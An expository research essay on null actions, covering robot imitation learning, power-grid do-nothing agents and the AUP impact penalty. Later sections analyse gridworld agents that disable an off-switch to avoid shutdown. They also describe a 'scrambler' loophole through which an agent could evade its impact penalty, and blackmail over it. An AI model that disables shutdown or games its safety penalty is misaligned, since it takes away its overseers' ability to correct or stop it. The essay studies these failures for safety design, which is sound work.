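Many robots now learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and a model learns to predict the person's command from the camera images. People hesitate, so the recordings contain steps where nothing happens. A model that copies such a step can get stuck, because the scene doesn't change, so the next camera image looks the same and the model predicts the same command again.

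*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. In one of its training datasets, BridgeData V2, every demonstration began with an all-zero action. During development, the model learned to output zeros and froze. Deleting the first step of every demonstration stopped the freezing in most cases.

The developers also wanted to compare OpenVLA with RT-2-X, an older model that had the same problem and that they could not retrain. Because RT-2-X's most likely action was often all zeros, they always used its second most likely action. Using the second choice only when the first was all zeros worked less well, probably because the extra query briefly interrupted the arm's motion.

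For the LIBERO data, OpenVLA's developers removed every no-op, which they defined as an action that meets two conditions:

1. Its translation and rotation components have "near-zero magnitude".
2. It does not change the state of the gripper.

Because of the gripper condition, whether an action is a no-op depends on what came before. Six zeros and a −1 are a no-op if the gripper is already open, but not if they open it. This definition therefore identifies when the robot is idle more accurately than the fixed no-op in the LIBERO helper code. *VLA-OS* (2025) adopted the definition word for word.

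The definition doesn't specify how near to zero a command must be. *Physical Words* (2026), which also filters out stationary steps, uses thresholds that depend on the robot, the type of command and the number of commands per second. It starts from the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data and then adjusts each threshold by hand. Some dependence on these factors is unavoidable, because an arm moving at a constant speed covers half the distance per step if it receives twice as many commands per second.

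Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested the effect of removing idle steps from the training recordings for a real robot arm costing a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. Each recording began with a wait, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. When Cowling trained a model called Diffusion Policy on these recordings, the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts and succeeded in 3. After Cowling cut the waits, which made up 17.4% of all frames, and retrained the model, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts and succeeded in 49.

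The arm in these recordings takes absolute joint angles, so the operator's wait appears as the starting pose, repeated about 80 times. A search for zeros would have missed these pauses. When a model froze, it kept commanding angles near the starting pose.

The wait can't be the only cause of the freezing. Two other models, ACT and π0.5, learned from the untrimmed recordings and started in all 610 of their attempts, while a third, SmolVLA, never started in 94 of 200. The models may differ partly because of how many commands each carries out before it takes a new observation. ACT carries out 100, or 3.3 seconds' worth, so even if it copied a typical wait exactly, it would begin to move before those commands ran out. But this doesn't explain why SmolVLA froze and π0.5 didn't, since both carry out 50 at a time. Cowling also reports that two retrained versions of Diffusion Policy started in most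 attempts despite learning from untrimmed recordings.

Chen and colleagues had less success with filtering. They tested models on nine simulated two-arm tasks, and 84.9% of one model's failures included a period of idling. They then filtered out actions when the command changed by less than 0.0015 from the previous one, and made the model carry out 40 commands at a time instead of 20. The share of failures with idling fell to 3.5%, but the model often completed fewer tasks than before, even after extensive tuning.

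I find their explanation convincing. People make small movements when they need precision, for example just before grasping a glass, so a filter based only on size removes some of the most important steps. Cowling cut only the wait at the start, before the operator did anything. Whether a tiny movement counts as doing nothing therefore depends on its purpose as well as its size.

Chen and colleagues got better results by leaving the pauses in the data and nudging the arm towards its starting position whenever it idled. This raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average in simulation, and by 15 to 35 points when a real robot hand had to plug in a connector. The training data for the real hand came from another program and contained no pauses, yet the model idled in 90% of its failures.

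Their thresholds for idling also varied. For one simulated model, the joints had to move less than 0.06 between successive blocks of 20 steps. For the real hand, consecutive predictions had to differ by less than 0.001 on average.

### Leaving a power grid alone

Power grid operators can redirect electricity by changing which lines connect to each other at a substation. If a line carries too much for too long, it disconnects and its load moves to other lines, which may fail in turn until there is a blackout. Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE, lets agents practise preventing this.

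An action in Grid2Op is a list of changes, and doing nothing is an empty list. The null action is natural in roughly the way it is for an Atari paddle, because a switch stays where someone last put it, although demand and generation keep changing. If an agent has reconnected ten lines and then does nothing, its ten changes remain, and restoring the original layout would take further actions. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems based on Grid2Op grids, separately measures how far the layout has moved from the initial one and finds that successful agents tend to reconfigure the grid actively.

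Comments in Grid2Op's code describe doing nothing as "often the best solution", in contrast to most reinforcement-learning environments. Yet an agent that always did nothing came last in every environment in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025). In an experiment in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, such an agent survived 20.9% of the steps and completed no episodes.

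The same experiment suggests how both can be true. The do-nothing agent had overloaded lines on only 0.185% of steps, so there was rarely an urgent reason to act, but on those few steps an action was necessary. Designers therefore often program an agent to do nothing until a line is close to its capacity.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) gives recent results for episodes of up to 8,064 steps, which is four weeks at Grid2Op's usual five minutes per step:

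| Agent | Steps survived | Share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | about 90 | 1.1% |
| Do nothing | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, adjusting power plants' output | about 1,670 | 20.7% |
| Rainbow PPO, from earlier work | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 7,486 | 92.8% |

The do-nothing agent lasted about three days, and the best agent lasted nearly four weeks. DQN, which had learned from experience, caused a blackout within about eight hours. Many actions can make a grid's condition worse, so an agent that acts at every step without having learned much can easily do more harm than one that never acts.

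The organisers of a 2022 competition, Learning to Run a Power Network, based their scoring scale on the do-nothing agent. According to *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), doing nothing scores 0, completing every episode scores 80, and reaching 100 also requires low energy losses and operating costs. Agents that bring the grid down sooner than the do-nothing agent can score as low as −100. In that paper's tests, the do-nothing agent survived a median of 229 steps. A "greedy" agent, which picks whichever action looks best for the next step, survived 1,014 and scored about 38.

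## An impact penalty computed with two different null actions

The organisers of the power-grid competition used a do-nothing agent to score other agents. An impact penalty makes the null action part of the reward, so treating a different action as null can change what an agent learns to do.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a good test case because its formula is short. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents it as a method for situations in which people give an agent the wrong reward and want to correct it later. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, correcting its reward comes too late. AUP therefore penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The hope is that preserving the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers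 should have given it. Turner's later dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP as a way to limit an agent's impact, but not as a reliable way to stop AI systems from seeking power.

### Where ∅ enters the formula

The designer supplies the task reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards, R₁ to Rₙ, one for each of the other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the Q-value of action a in state s for an agent pursuing auxiliary goal i. Then:

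penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The agent learns to maximise the adjusted reward, and the weight λ determines how cautious it is. Because the penalty uses absolute values, an agent is penalised for becoming more able to pursue a goal as well as for becoming less able. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that avoids shutdown is more able to pursue goals than it would be if switched off.

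The null action is the point of comparison in the penalty. It also sets the scale, which is needed because Q-values can be of any size. If the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by ten, the penalty and the scale both grow tenfold, so the adjusted reward stays the same.

The designer may instead divide by the penalty of some mild action. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 blog post that introduced AUP, uses a signal to a device that makes one paperclip. The scale still depends on ∅, because the penalty for making the paperclip is measured against ∅. The designer also couldn't then name the mild action ∅, because its penalty would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

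The null action enters a third time when an action has delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal pays one point for every step the agent stays on. Turner and colleagues usually set γ to 0.996. Disabling the switch at once has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Waiting, the null action, has a Q-value of γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because an agent pursuing this goal could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, only 1, although disabling it determines whether the agent stays on.

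Their remedy is to use a rollout, which predicts what happens if the agent takes an action and then repeats ∅ for several steps. The agent is still on after "disable, ∅, ∅, …" but off after "∅, ∅, ∅, …", so the penalty rises to about 250.

Turner and colleagues "assume the existence of a no-op action", ∅, and leave it to the designer to supply one. The 2018 post calls it "the privileged null action".

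### Three baselines

AUP compares each action with ∅ at the moment the agent takes it. This is one of three baselines that both Turner and colleagues and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* discuss:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. It gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that it had nothing to do with, such as a person eating sushi from a conveyor belt.
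- The inaction baseline is the state that the environment would now be in if the agent had taken ∅ at every step so far. An agent using it leaves the sushi alone, but may undo its own work. After earning a reward for taking a vase off a belt, it may put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without its help.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken ∅ instead of its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, ∅ leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

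Only the starting-state baseline does not require a null action (∅). Turner and colleagues' version of AUP with this baseline still uses ∅ in the scale and the rollouts.

Krakovna once thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better than the inaction baseline, but she has since changed her mind. On AXRP, she gave the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, ∅ leaves it open, so the stepwise baseline penalises the agent for closing it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the same example and calls for a new baseline, under which an agent would close the door but not put the vase back on the belt.

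### Renaming the actions changes no penalty

Suppose someone relabels an environment with the one-to-one maps f for states and g_s for actions, and carries all the rewards over. The symbol ∅ stays with the same action, so the null action in state f(s) is now g_s(∅). Every penalty then stays the same, for the following reasons:

1. Give each renamed action its old Q-value, so that Q′ᵢ(f(s), g_s(a)) = Qᵢ(s, a).
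2. These values satisfy the Q-value equation of the relabelled process. The rewards and probabilities carry over, and the best action in the next state is worth as much as before, because renaming neither adds nor removes an action.
3. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, the equation has only one solution. The values from step 1 are therefore the correct Q-values of the relabelled process.
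4. The penalty of g_s(a) in f(s) is the sum of |Q′ᵢ(f(s), g_s(a)) − Q′ᵢ(f(s), g_s(∅))|. By step 1, this equals the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, which is the old penalty of a in s.

The same substitution works for the scale and therefore for the adjusted reward. It also works for rollouts, because each step of the renamed null action leads to the renamed version of the state that the original null action reaches.

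Turner and colleagues criticise a rival measure, empowerment, for being "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe later. They don't give an example, but the problem can arise if the measure considers sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance. Suppose a coin toss puts an agent in one of two rooms, each with a button A that opens a door to the garden and a button B that opens a door to the street. If the agent chooses a button before the toss, its choice determines where it will end up, which is one bit of information. If the names of the buttons are then swapped in one room only, the choice no longer carries any information about where the agent will end up, so its empowerment falls to zero. An agent that sees which room it is in before pressing a button can still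 reach either place, so its Q-values, and therefore AUP, don't change.

AUP therefore has an advantage over this version of empowerment when someone renames the actions. But empowerment doesn't need a null action, so designating a different one doesn't affect it.

### How much re-designation can change

Let o be the present null action and b the one that a designer wants to use instead. Write P_o(a) for the penalty of action a when o is null, and P_b(a) for its penalty when b is null, both in the same state and before dividing by the scale. For any three numbers x, y and z, the triangle inequality implies that

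| |x − y| − |x − z| | ≤ |y − z|.

For each auxiliary goal, let x be the Q-value of a, y that of b and z that of o. Adding up over all the goals gives

|P_b(a) − P_o(a)| ≤ P_o(b).

Changing the null action from o to b therefore changes the penalty of any action by at most P_o(b), the old penalty of b. This limit can't be any lower, because the penalty of b always falls from P_o(b) to zero and the penalty of o always rises from zero to P_o(b).

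A designer unsure which of two actions to treat as null can use this limit to check how much the choice matters. For the raised and centred joystick positions in Phoenix, the limit is zero. In a game where a submarine survives under one action but is lost under the other, the limit will usually be large.

The scale complicates matters a little. Let S_o and S_b be the scales under the two null actions. They also differ by at most P_o(b), and the change in the scaled penalty is

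P_b(a)/S_b − P_o(a)/S_o = [P_b(a) − P_o(a)]/S_b + P_o(a) · [S_o − S_b]/(S_o · S_b).

Each difference in square brackets is at most P_o(b) in size, so the scaled penalty changes by at most

(P_o(b)/S_b) · (1 + P_o(a)/S_o).

This can be very large if S_b is small, which happens when the new null action leaves the agent able to achieve very little.

The bound doesn't carry over to rollouts, because they repeat the null action. Suppose a lever breaks a vase only if the agent pulls it twice in a row. One pull followed by waiting does no harm, so pulling the lever has no penalty when waiting is the null action. But if pulling the lever is the null action, the rollout pulls it repeatedly and the vase breaks. Carrying the vase to safety then prevents the breakage, so the penalty for carrying it may rise sharply, even though the bound would allow no change.

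The designer also decides how long "doing nothing" lasts. The 2018 post uses the triangle inequality to show that dividing a plan into finer steps can raise its total penalty but never lower it. The post argues that this is acceptable because it makes the agent more cautious. AUP can therefore depend on how the designer divides time into actions, though not on what the actions are called.

### A car that waits or steers

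This example, with invented numbers, shows how re-designating the null action can change an agent's choice. A car can wait, which leaves its controls as they are, or it can brake or steer. The two auxiliary goals are reaching the next town and stopping at a nearby shop. The weight λ is 1, and we assume the car can earn the same adjusted reward afterwards whichever action it takes, so only the present step matters.

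| | wait | brake | steer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value for the town | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Q-value for the shop | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Task reward | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Penalty ÷ scale, with wait as ∅ | 0 ÷ 20 | 6 ÷ 20 | 4 ÷ 20 |
| **Adjusted reward, with wait as ∅** | **0.15** | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Penalty ÷ scale, with brake as ∅ | 6 ÷ 18 | 0 ÷ 18 | 2 ÷ 18 |
| **Adjusted reward, with brake as ∅** | −0.18 | 0 | **0.14** |

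Steering, for example, differs from waiting by 3 for the town and 1 for the shop, for a penalty of 4, but it differs from braking by only 1 for each goal. The car therefore waits when the null action is wait and steers when it is brake, even though the road, the car and all the goals are the same.

Either designation is defensible. Most cars keep rolling when the driver leaves the controls alone, but many trains have a dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

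The changes in the penalties also stay within the bound. Braking had a penalty of 6 when waiting was the null action, so no penalty can change by more than 6. The penalties for waiting and braking change by exactly 6, and the penalty for steering changes by 2. The car chooses differently because of the new comparison, not the new scale. If we kept the scale at 20 and changed only the comparison, steering would still score highest, with 0.15 against 0 for braking and −0.15 for waiting.

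The result doesn't depend on a carefully chosen weight either:

| Weight λ | Choice with wait as ∅ | Choice with brake as ∅ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.5 | steer | steer |
| 0.5 to 2.25 | wait | steer |
| above 2.25 | wait | brake |

When the penalty weight is low, the task reward determines what the cars do, and both act the same way. When it is high, each car takes the null action its designer chose, ∅, because that is the only action without a penalty. Making an agent more cautious therefore makes the choice of null action more important. Turner and colleagues' default weight, 0.67, is in the range where one car waits and the other steers.

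### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, where the agent could move up, down, left or right or take ∅, which left it where it was. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. In four of the worlds, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, and in the fifth, it earned this for saving a vase. Each world also had a side effect that the agent should avoid:

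- In Options, the agent could push a crate into a corner, from which it could never get it out.
- In Damage, it could bump into a person who was pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, it could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- In Offset, it could take the vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, it could block a pallet that was on its way to a person.

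The score was the task reward, minus 2 if the side effect occurred, but the agent never observed this deduction. There were usually 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. None of them was defined in terms of crates or people.

One version, model-free AUP, learned from experience over 6,000 episodes and compared single steps without rollouts. Turner and colleagues averaged its performance over 50 trials. It reached the best outcome in every world except Correction. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects.

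The other versions of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. In an ablation study, which changes one part of a method at a time, Turner and colleagues replaced the stepwise baseline with each of the other two baselines. They also tried a "decrease" version, which penalises only losses of ability. For comparison, they included an agent with no penalty and one with Krakovna and her co-authors' relative reachability penalty, which measures how many states an agent has made harder to reach.

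| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
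| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures in Offset and Interference are what we would expect from the baselines. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt in Offset, and with the starting-state baseline, it stopped the pallet in Interference.

Correction depends most directly on ∅. The agent can't reach the goal before the shutdown, so the best outcome is to leave the switch alone and let the episode end. If it repeats ∅, it gets shut down and can't pursue any of the auxiliary goals. Disabling the switch preserves these abilities, which is a large change from ∅, so the planning agent accepts the shutdown. Model-free AUP disables the switch because, without rollouts, it doesn't account for the later shutdown. The "decrease" version also disables it, because staying on only increases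 the agent's abilities.

Suppose instead that the designer had chosen the move into the off-switch as ∅. At the last step at which the agent can still disable the switch, the null action would keep the agent on. Waiting would lead to shutdown and the loss of every auxiliary goal, so the agent would incur a large penalty for accepting the shutdown and none for preventing it. Turner and colleagues didn't run this version, but it follows from the formula, because the absolute difference between two actions is the same whichever one is the baseline. AUP therefore behaves well in Correction partly because the designer chose a null action that lets the shutdown go ahead.

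Another of their results hardly depends on the choice of null action. When λ was above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal. All the auxiliary Q-values are zero once an episode is over, so the penalty for ending it is the sum of the null action's Q-values. The penalty is divided by a scale equal to the same sum, so the agent loses exactly λ, which is more than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. This holds for any null action that doesn't itself end the episode.

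Krakovna and her co-authors ran similar experiments, with 20 random seeds for each combination of baseline and difference measure. With the starting-state baseline, agents using AUP's measure or relative reachability took the sushi off its belt. With the inaction baseline, most penalties led agents to put the vase back, but none did with the stepwise baseline.

These experiments and Turner and colleagues' ablation varied the baseline, the measure or the weight. They show that it matters whether an agent compares its latest action or its whole history with doing nothing. But they kept the same action as ∅, so they don't show what would happen if "doing nothing" meant "up".

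### Letting go of the wheel

The best-known objection to using a no-op as the baseline is a driving example in Krakovna and her co-authors' paper on relative reachability. An agent is driving along a winding road, where a no-op at any point would lead to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

With AUP, there is also a problem in the opposite direction. Since the penalty counts gains as well as losses, an agent that avoids a crash pays for everything that it can still do as a result. Suppose each step is long enough for the car to crash if the driver lets go, and the auxiliary Q-values add up to 20 if the car stays on the road and 1 if it crashes:

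| Null action | Action with a penalty | Penalty | Scale | Scaled penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| let go | stay on the road | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| stay on the road | let go | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |

The penalty before scaling is the same in both rows, but the formula divides it by a much smaller scale when ∅ is "let go". The agent would then need a task reward of more than 19 times λ to make staying on the road worthwhile. A worse crash would raise this threshold and give the agent a stronger reason to let the crash happen.

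A real car doesn't crash because the driver lets go for a tenth of a second. With steps that short and no rollouts, an agent that takes ∅ once can grab the wheel again, so the auxiliary Q-values barely fall and staying on the road incurs almost no penalty. But rollouts repeat ∅ until the car leaves the road, which brings back a penalty of about 19. Turner and colleagues compute the scale from a single step, so it would stay near 20, and the scaled penalty would be about 0.95 times λ. The agent would incur this penalty at every step, since the stepwise baseline starts afresh each time.

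AUP needs the rollouts to accept the shutdown in Correction, so leaving them out isn't a good solution. With both the shutdown and the crash, repeating ∅ leads to an event that leaves the agent unable to do anything, and a cautious agent lets it happen. People want this if the event is a shutdown by the operator, but not if it is a crash. A reader's comment on the 2018 post, which Turner published as TurnTrout, makes a similar point about the off-switch. The switch could be a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should respect, or merely an obstacle, which it should remove, and the gridworld gives the agent no way to tell which.

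Another reply is to start the comparison before the journey. With the inaction baseline, doing nothing would then mean that the car never left the garage, which is safe. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this fails if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. One could also treat the whole journey as a single action, "drive to the shop", so that the agent compares going with not going. The penalty would then be too coarse to distinguish a careful journey from one in which coffee was spilled.

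The most direct reply is to choose a better null action, or a null policy that defines doing nothing in each state. Krakovna and her co-authors suggest following the road, but admit it is hard to define such a baseline without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts design a policy known to be safe, which takes time and isn't always possible. They regard choosing a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for those tasks. They think taking no action would often be safe enough for a cleaning robot.

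Part of the disagreement is about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent safe behaviour. On AXRP, Krakovna describes it as what would happen by default, so that the agent isn't blamed for changes it didn't cause. If a baseline only has to separate the agent's effects from everything else, letting go of the wheel is a reasonable baseline, because the driver does prevent a crash by steering. It becomes a bad one when the agent is also rewarded for staying close to it, as under AUP.

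In two proposals described in 2026 papers, Kosoy's and the scheme for insuring AI agents, the reference point depends on its purpose. For the car, Kosoy's reference point would be handing control to a human driver, and the insurance scheme's could be whatever the insurer and the operator had agreed on before the journey.

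## A device that permutes the agent's actions

A designer can change a car's null action from waiting to braking. In 2018, soon after Turner published the first version of AUP, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a device that would let an agent make much the same change itself.

The device, which he called a scrambler, sits between the agent and the rest of the world. It is off at first, and one particular action turns it on. From then on, it replaces every action that the agent sends with another one:

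number delivered = number sent + f(history), modulo l.

Here l is the number of actions, ∅ is number 0, and f(history) is a whole number that depends on what has happened so far. "Modulo l" means that the count starts again at 0 after l − 1. The agent knows the rule. Armstrong calls everything beyond the device the outer world. It responds only to what the device delivers.

Take a cart on a quay that will fall into the water if it moves forward three times. It can wait (0), move one cell forward (1) or move one cell back (2). At the first step, the agent can also press a switch, which turns on the scrambler and leaves the cart where it is. If f is always 1, the numbers then have these effects:

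| Number sent | Scrambler off | Scrambler on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (∅) | wait | forward |
| 1 | forward | back |
| 2 | back | wait |

To make the cart wait once the scrambler is on, the agent has to send 2.

### Why pressing the switch gets a large penalty

The first version of AUP evaluates every action in a plan using a rollout that runs to the end of the plan. Suppose the plan has four steps and there are three goals, each to reach a different spot on the quay. Each goal has a weight of one third and scores 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 otherwise.

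1. If the agent sends 0 four times, the cart waits four times. All three goals score 1.
2. If the agent presses the switch and then sends 0 three times, the cart moves forward three times and falls into the water. All three goals score 0.
3. The penalty for pressing the switch is the weighted sum of the differences, which is 1. No action can have a higher penalty in this version.

The formula then divides the penalty by an allowance, which is a multiple of the penalty for making one paperclip. If the allowance is 0.2, the scaled penalty is 5. The agent can't score more than 1 on its main goal, so it will never press the switch.

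The rollout consists only of zeros, whatever the agent plans to do after pressing the switch. This is true even if the agent plans to send 2 at every step, which would leave the cart where it is.

A constant shift of 1 is the worst case for this cart. If the shift could be 0, 1 or 2 at each step, there would be 27 patterns over three steps, and only one would take the cart into the water. Armstrong's f is a pseudo-random function, so he expects the two rollouts to end in very different places. He adds that someone could also choose f to make the penalty as large as possible.

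### What the agent can still do

With the scrambler on, the agent can still move the cart exactly as before, because each of the three movements still has a number. Armstrong compares the device to a translation of the agent's actions into another language.

This follows from a general result about homomorphisms, a kind of map between Markov decision processes. A homomorphism may merge several states into one and match actions differently in each state, provided that the rewards and transition probabilities agree. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains that a homomorphism preserves optimal values. For the cart, the map ignores whether the scrambler is on and replaces each number sent with the number delivered. For any goal that concerns only the cart's position, the optimal value is therefore the same whether the scrambler is on or off.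 If the shift varies, the state must also include enough of the history to determine the current shift, much as it must include the previous action in Atari games with sticky actions.

The result depends on the agent knowing the rule. An agent that didn't know it might drive the cart into the water while trying to keep it still, and would have lost some control in the ordinary sense. If the shift were constant, the agent could recover quickly, because it could work out the shift by sending one number and watching the cart.

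The result also depends on the goals. In Turner's first version, goals can refer to both the numbers the agent sends and what it observes. Turning the scrambler on makes the easy goal "send 1 and see the cart move forward" impossible, and the impossible goal "send 0 and see the cart move forward" easy. Goals like these would add to the penalty even without a rollout, but they have little to do with the outer world.

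Whether the scrambler has changed the agent's situation also depends on how one compares states. One method, bisimulation, treats two states as equivalent only if actions with the same name lead to equivalent results in both. Joosten and Küfer regard relying on names as a weakness. Rotating a Go board changes nothing important about the game, but bisimulation can't treat the two positions as equivalent, because the corresponding moves have different names. It would also separate "cart here, scrambler off" from "cart here, scrambler on", since sending 1 moves the cart forward in one and back in the other. A comparison that can match 1 in the first state with 0 in the second treats them as equivalent.

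### Turner's reply

Turner was at first unsure what Armstrong meant. If Armstrong meant that the agent would expect to act at random instead of doing nothing, Turner didn't see why it would, because the do-nothing part of a rollout is hard-coded. The agent doesn't search its list of actions for one that qualifies as null.

Armstrong wrote that the scrambler is technically part of the environment but only switches the agent's actions, and that this switching disrupts the calculation of the penalty.

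Turner then asked whether the penalty shouldn't be high, since the device impedes the agent's ability to not act in the future. Armstrong agreed that it is high by definition. But an agent that knows the rule can easily make ∅ reach the outer world by sending the right number at each step. He therefore thought the penalty no longer matched the intuitive idea of not acting.

Turner answered that this confuses "do what we mean" with "do what we programmed". The program's do-nothing plan is to send ∅, and turning on the scrambler changes what happens when the agent follows that plan. AUP assumes a privileged null action, so it matters that the scrambler affects that action. Turner added that the penalty would be about zero if the scrambler swapped only the other actions.

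The cart example confirms this. Suppose a different device swaps 1 and 2 but leaves 0 alone. After the agent turns it on, three zeros still make the cart wait three times, and the agent can still reach every spot on the quay by swapping the two numbers itself, so the penalty is zero. Armstrong's device can't swap 1 and 2 while leaving 0 alone, because a shift that leaves 0 unchanged leaves every other number unchanged too.

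Armstrong accepted Turner's point, which he took to be that the scrambler has a high impact because it interferes with the ability to measure low impact correctly. But the scrambler could receive a large penalty even if the agent ended up having little effect on the world, which suggested to Armstrong that AUP measures something subtly different from what people think it does.

He didn't think this was a serious practical problem. An agent that overestimates the impact of a harmless action will avoid it, which isn't "conceptually clean" but shouldn't lead to bad behaviour. The only exception he could think of was blackmail, in which someone offers to keep the scrambler off in exchange for some of what the agent wants.

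Turner's answer explains the penalty by an assumption that some readers of TurnTrout's 2018 post had doubts about. One commenter mentioned "well-known issues" with needing a special status quo, including how to work out what people would consider the default action.

### A reason to penalise the scrambler

Turner wanted people to be able to switch off an AUP agent in the middle of a plan without causing a disaster. The rollouts help with this because they simulate, after each action, what would happen if the agent did nothing more. This is a better defence of the penalty than saying that its formula assumes a privileged action.

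Suppose the cart's control link carries a 0 whenever the agent is off. With the scrambler on, the cart is safe only while the agent keeps sending 2. If the operator shuts the agent down or the program crashes, the link carries zeros and the cart rolls into the water. Pressing the switch therefore makes the cart's safety depend on the agent continuing to run. A cautious designer would want to penalize that, even though nothing in the outer world has moved yet.

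But if the link sends nothing when the agent is off, and the scrambler delivers nothing when it receives nothing, the cart stays where it is. The penalty would still be 1, because the rollout still sends zeros, but the danger would be gone. So whether Turner's measure detects a real risk here depends on the wiring, which isn't in the transition table of the cart and scrambler. Krakovna and her co-authors assume that the no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off. That assumption would answer the question, but a designer would have to check that it holds after the agent presses the switch as well as before.

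### Without rollouts, the scrambler becomes a loophole

Turner and colleagues later tested AUP with and without rollouts. They didn't include a scrambler, but their formulas imply that the two kinds of agent would treat one very differently.

If the goals concern only the cart's position, the one-step penalty for pressing the switch is zero. The cart is in the same place whether the agent presses the switch or waits, and the agent can do just as much from there. (With the random auxiliary rewards from the experiments, the penalty would probably not be exactly zero, because "scrambler on" would count as a different state.)

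This removes Armstrong's false alarm, but the agent can now change what its later actions are compared with. Consider again the car that can wait, brake or steer. Number these actions 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the car can turn on a scrambler at no cost:

| Scrambler | What sending ∅ does | Best choice | Adjusted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | wait | wait | 0.15 |
| on, shift of 1 | brake | steer | 0.14 |
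| on, shift of 2 | steer | steer | 0.25 |

With a shift of 2, the car steers when it sends ∅, so steering carries no penalty and earns its full task reward. An agent that compares single steps would have an incentive to use this device, because it could turn it on without penalty and then steer without being penalized for any of the consequences. With rollouts, the car would be penalized for pressing the switch, because the rollout would include all the steering that follows.

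The same table gives some idea of what a blackmailer could demand. A car without rollouts loses about 0.01 points a step if someone turns on a scrambler with a shift of 1, so it would give up at most that much to prevent that. The threat would be more serious if the scrambled ∅ sent the car off the road. A small scale could then make the penalty for staying on the road very large, as with the driver who lets go of the wheel.

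With rollouts, the threat might not work. Suppose someone will turn on the cart's scrambler unless the agent pays. If the agent sends only zeros, it doesn't pay, so the scrambler comes on and the cart ends up in the water. If the agent pays and then sends zeros, the cart stays on the quay. The difference is the same as before, so paying gets the same penalty of 1 as turning the scrambler on, and an agent that would never press the switch would never pay either.

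In a later review of the 2018 post, Turner describes the central idea differently and proposes that an agent should maximise its own goal while penalising itself for becoming more able to achieve that goal. If one still measures the change with rollouts of ∅, the agent would get no penalty for pressing the switch when the cart rolls into the water, since the agent becomes less able to achieve anything. It would get a penalty only if the scrambled ∅ took the cart somewhere useful, such as a charging station.

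### Sent or delivered

Armstrong and Turner agree about what the device does, but they use different definitions of the null action. For Turner, ∅ is a number that the agent sends. Armstrong's intuitive version of not acting is that ∅ reaches the outer world. While the scrambler is off, these are the same thing. Once it is on, they give different results for the cart:

| Definition of ∅ | Penalty for the switch, one step | Penalty for the switch, with rollouts | Later actions compared with |
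| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the agent sends 0 | 0 | 1 | moving forward |
| the cart receives 0 | 0 | 0 | waiting |

The second definition avoids both the false alarm and the loophole. To use it, the agent would fill its rollouts with whatever number makes the device deliver 0, which is 2 for a shift of 1.

However, the definition requires someone to decide where the outer world begins. Suppose the switch changes the wiring inside the cart, instead of being a separate box, so that a signal of 0 now drives the wheels forward. The transition table is the same as before. When the cart receives 0, the agent has done nothing if the outer world begins at the cart's socket, but it has moved the cart if the outer world begins at the wheels. It also isn't clear how the definition applies to a device that delivers only 1 or 2, because then no number the agent could send would count as doing nothing.

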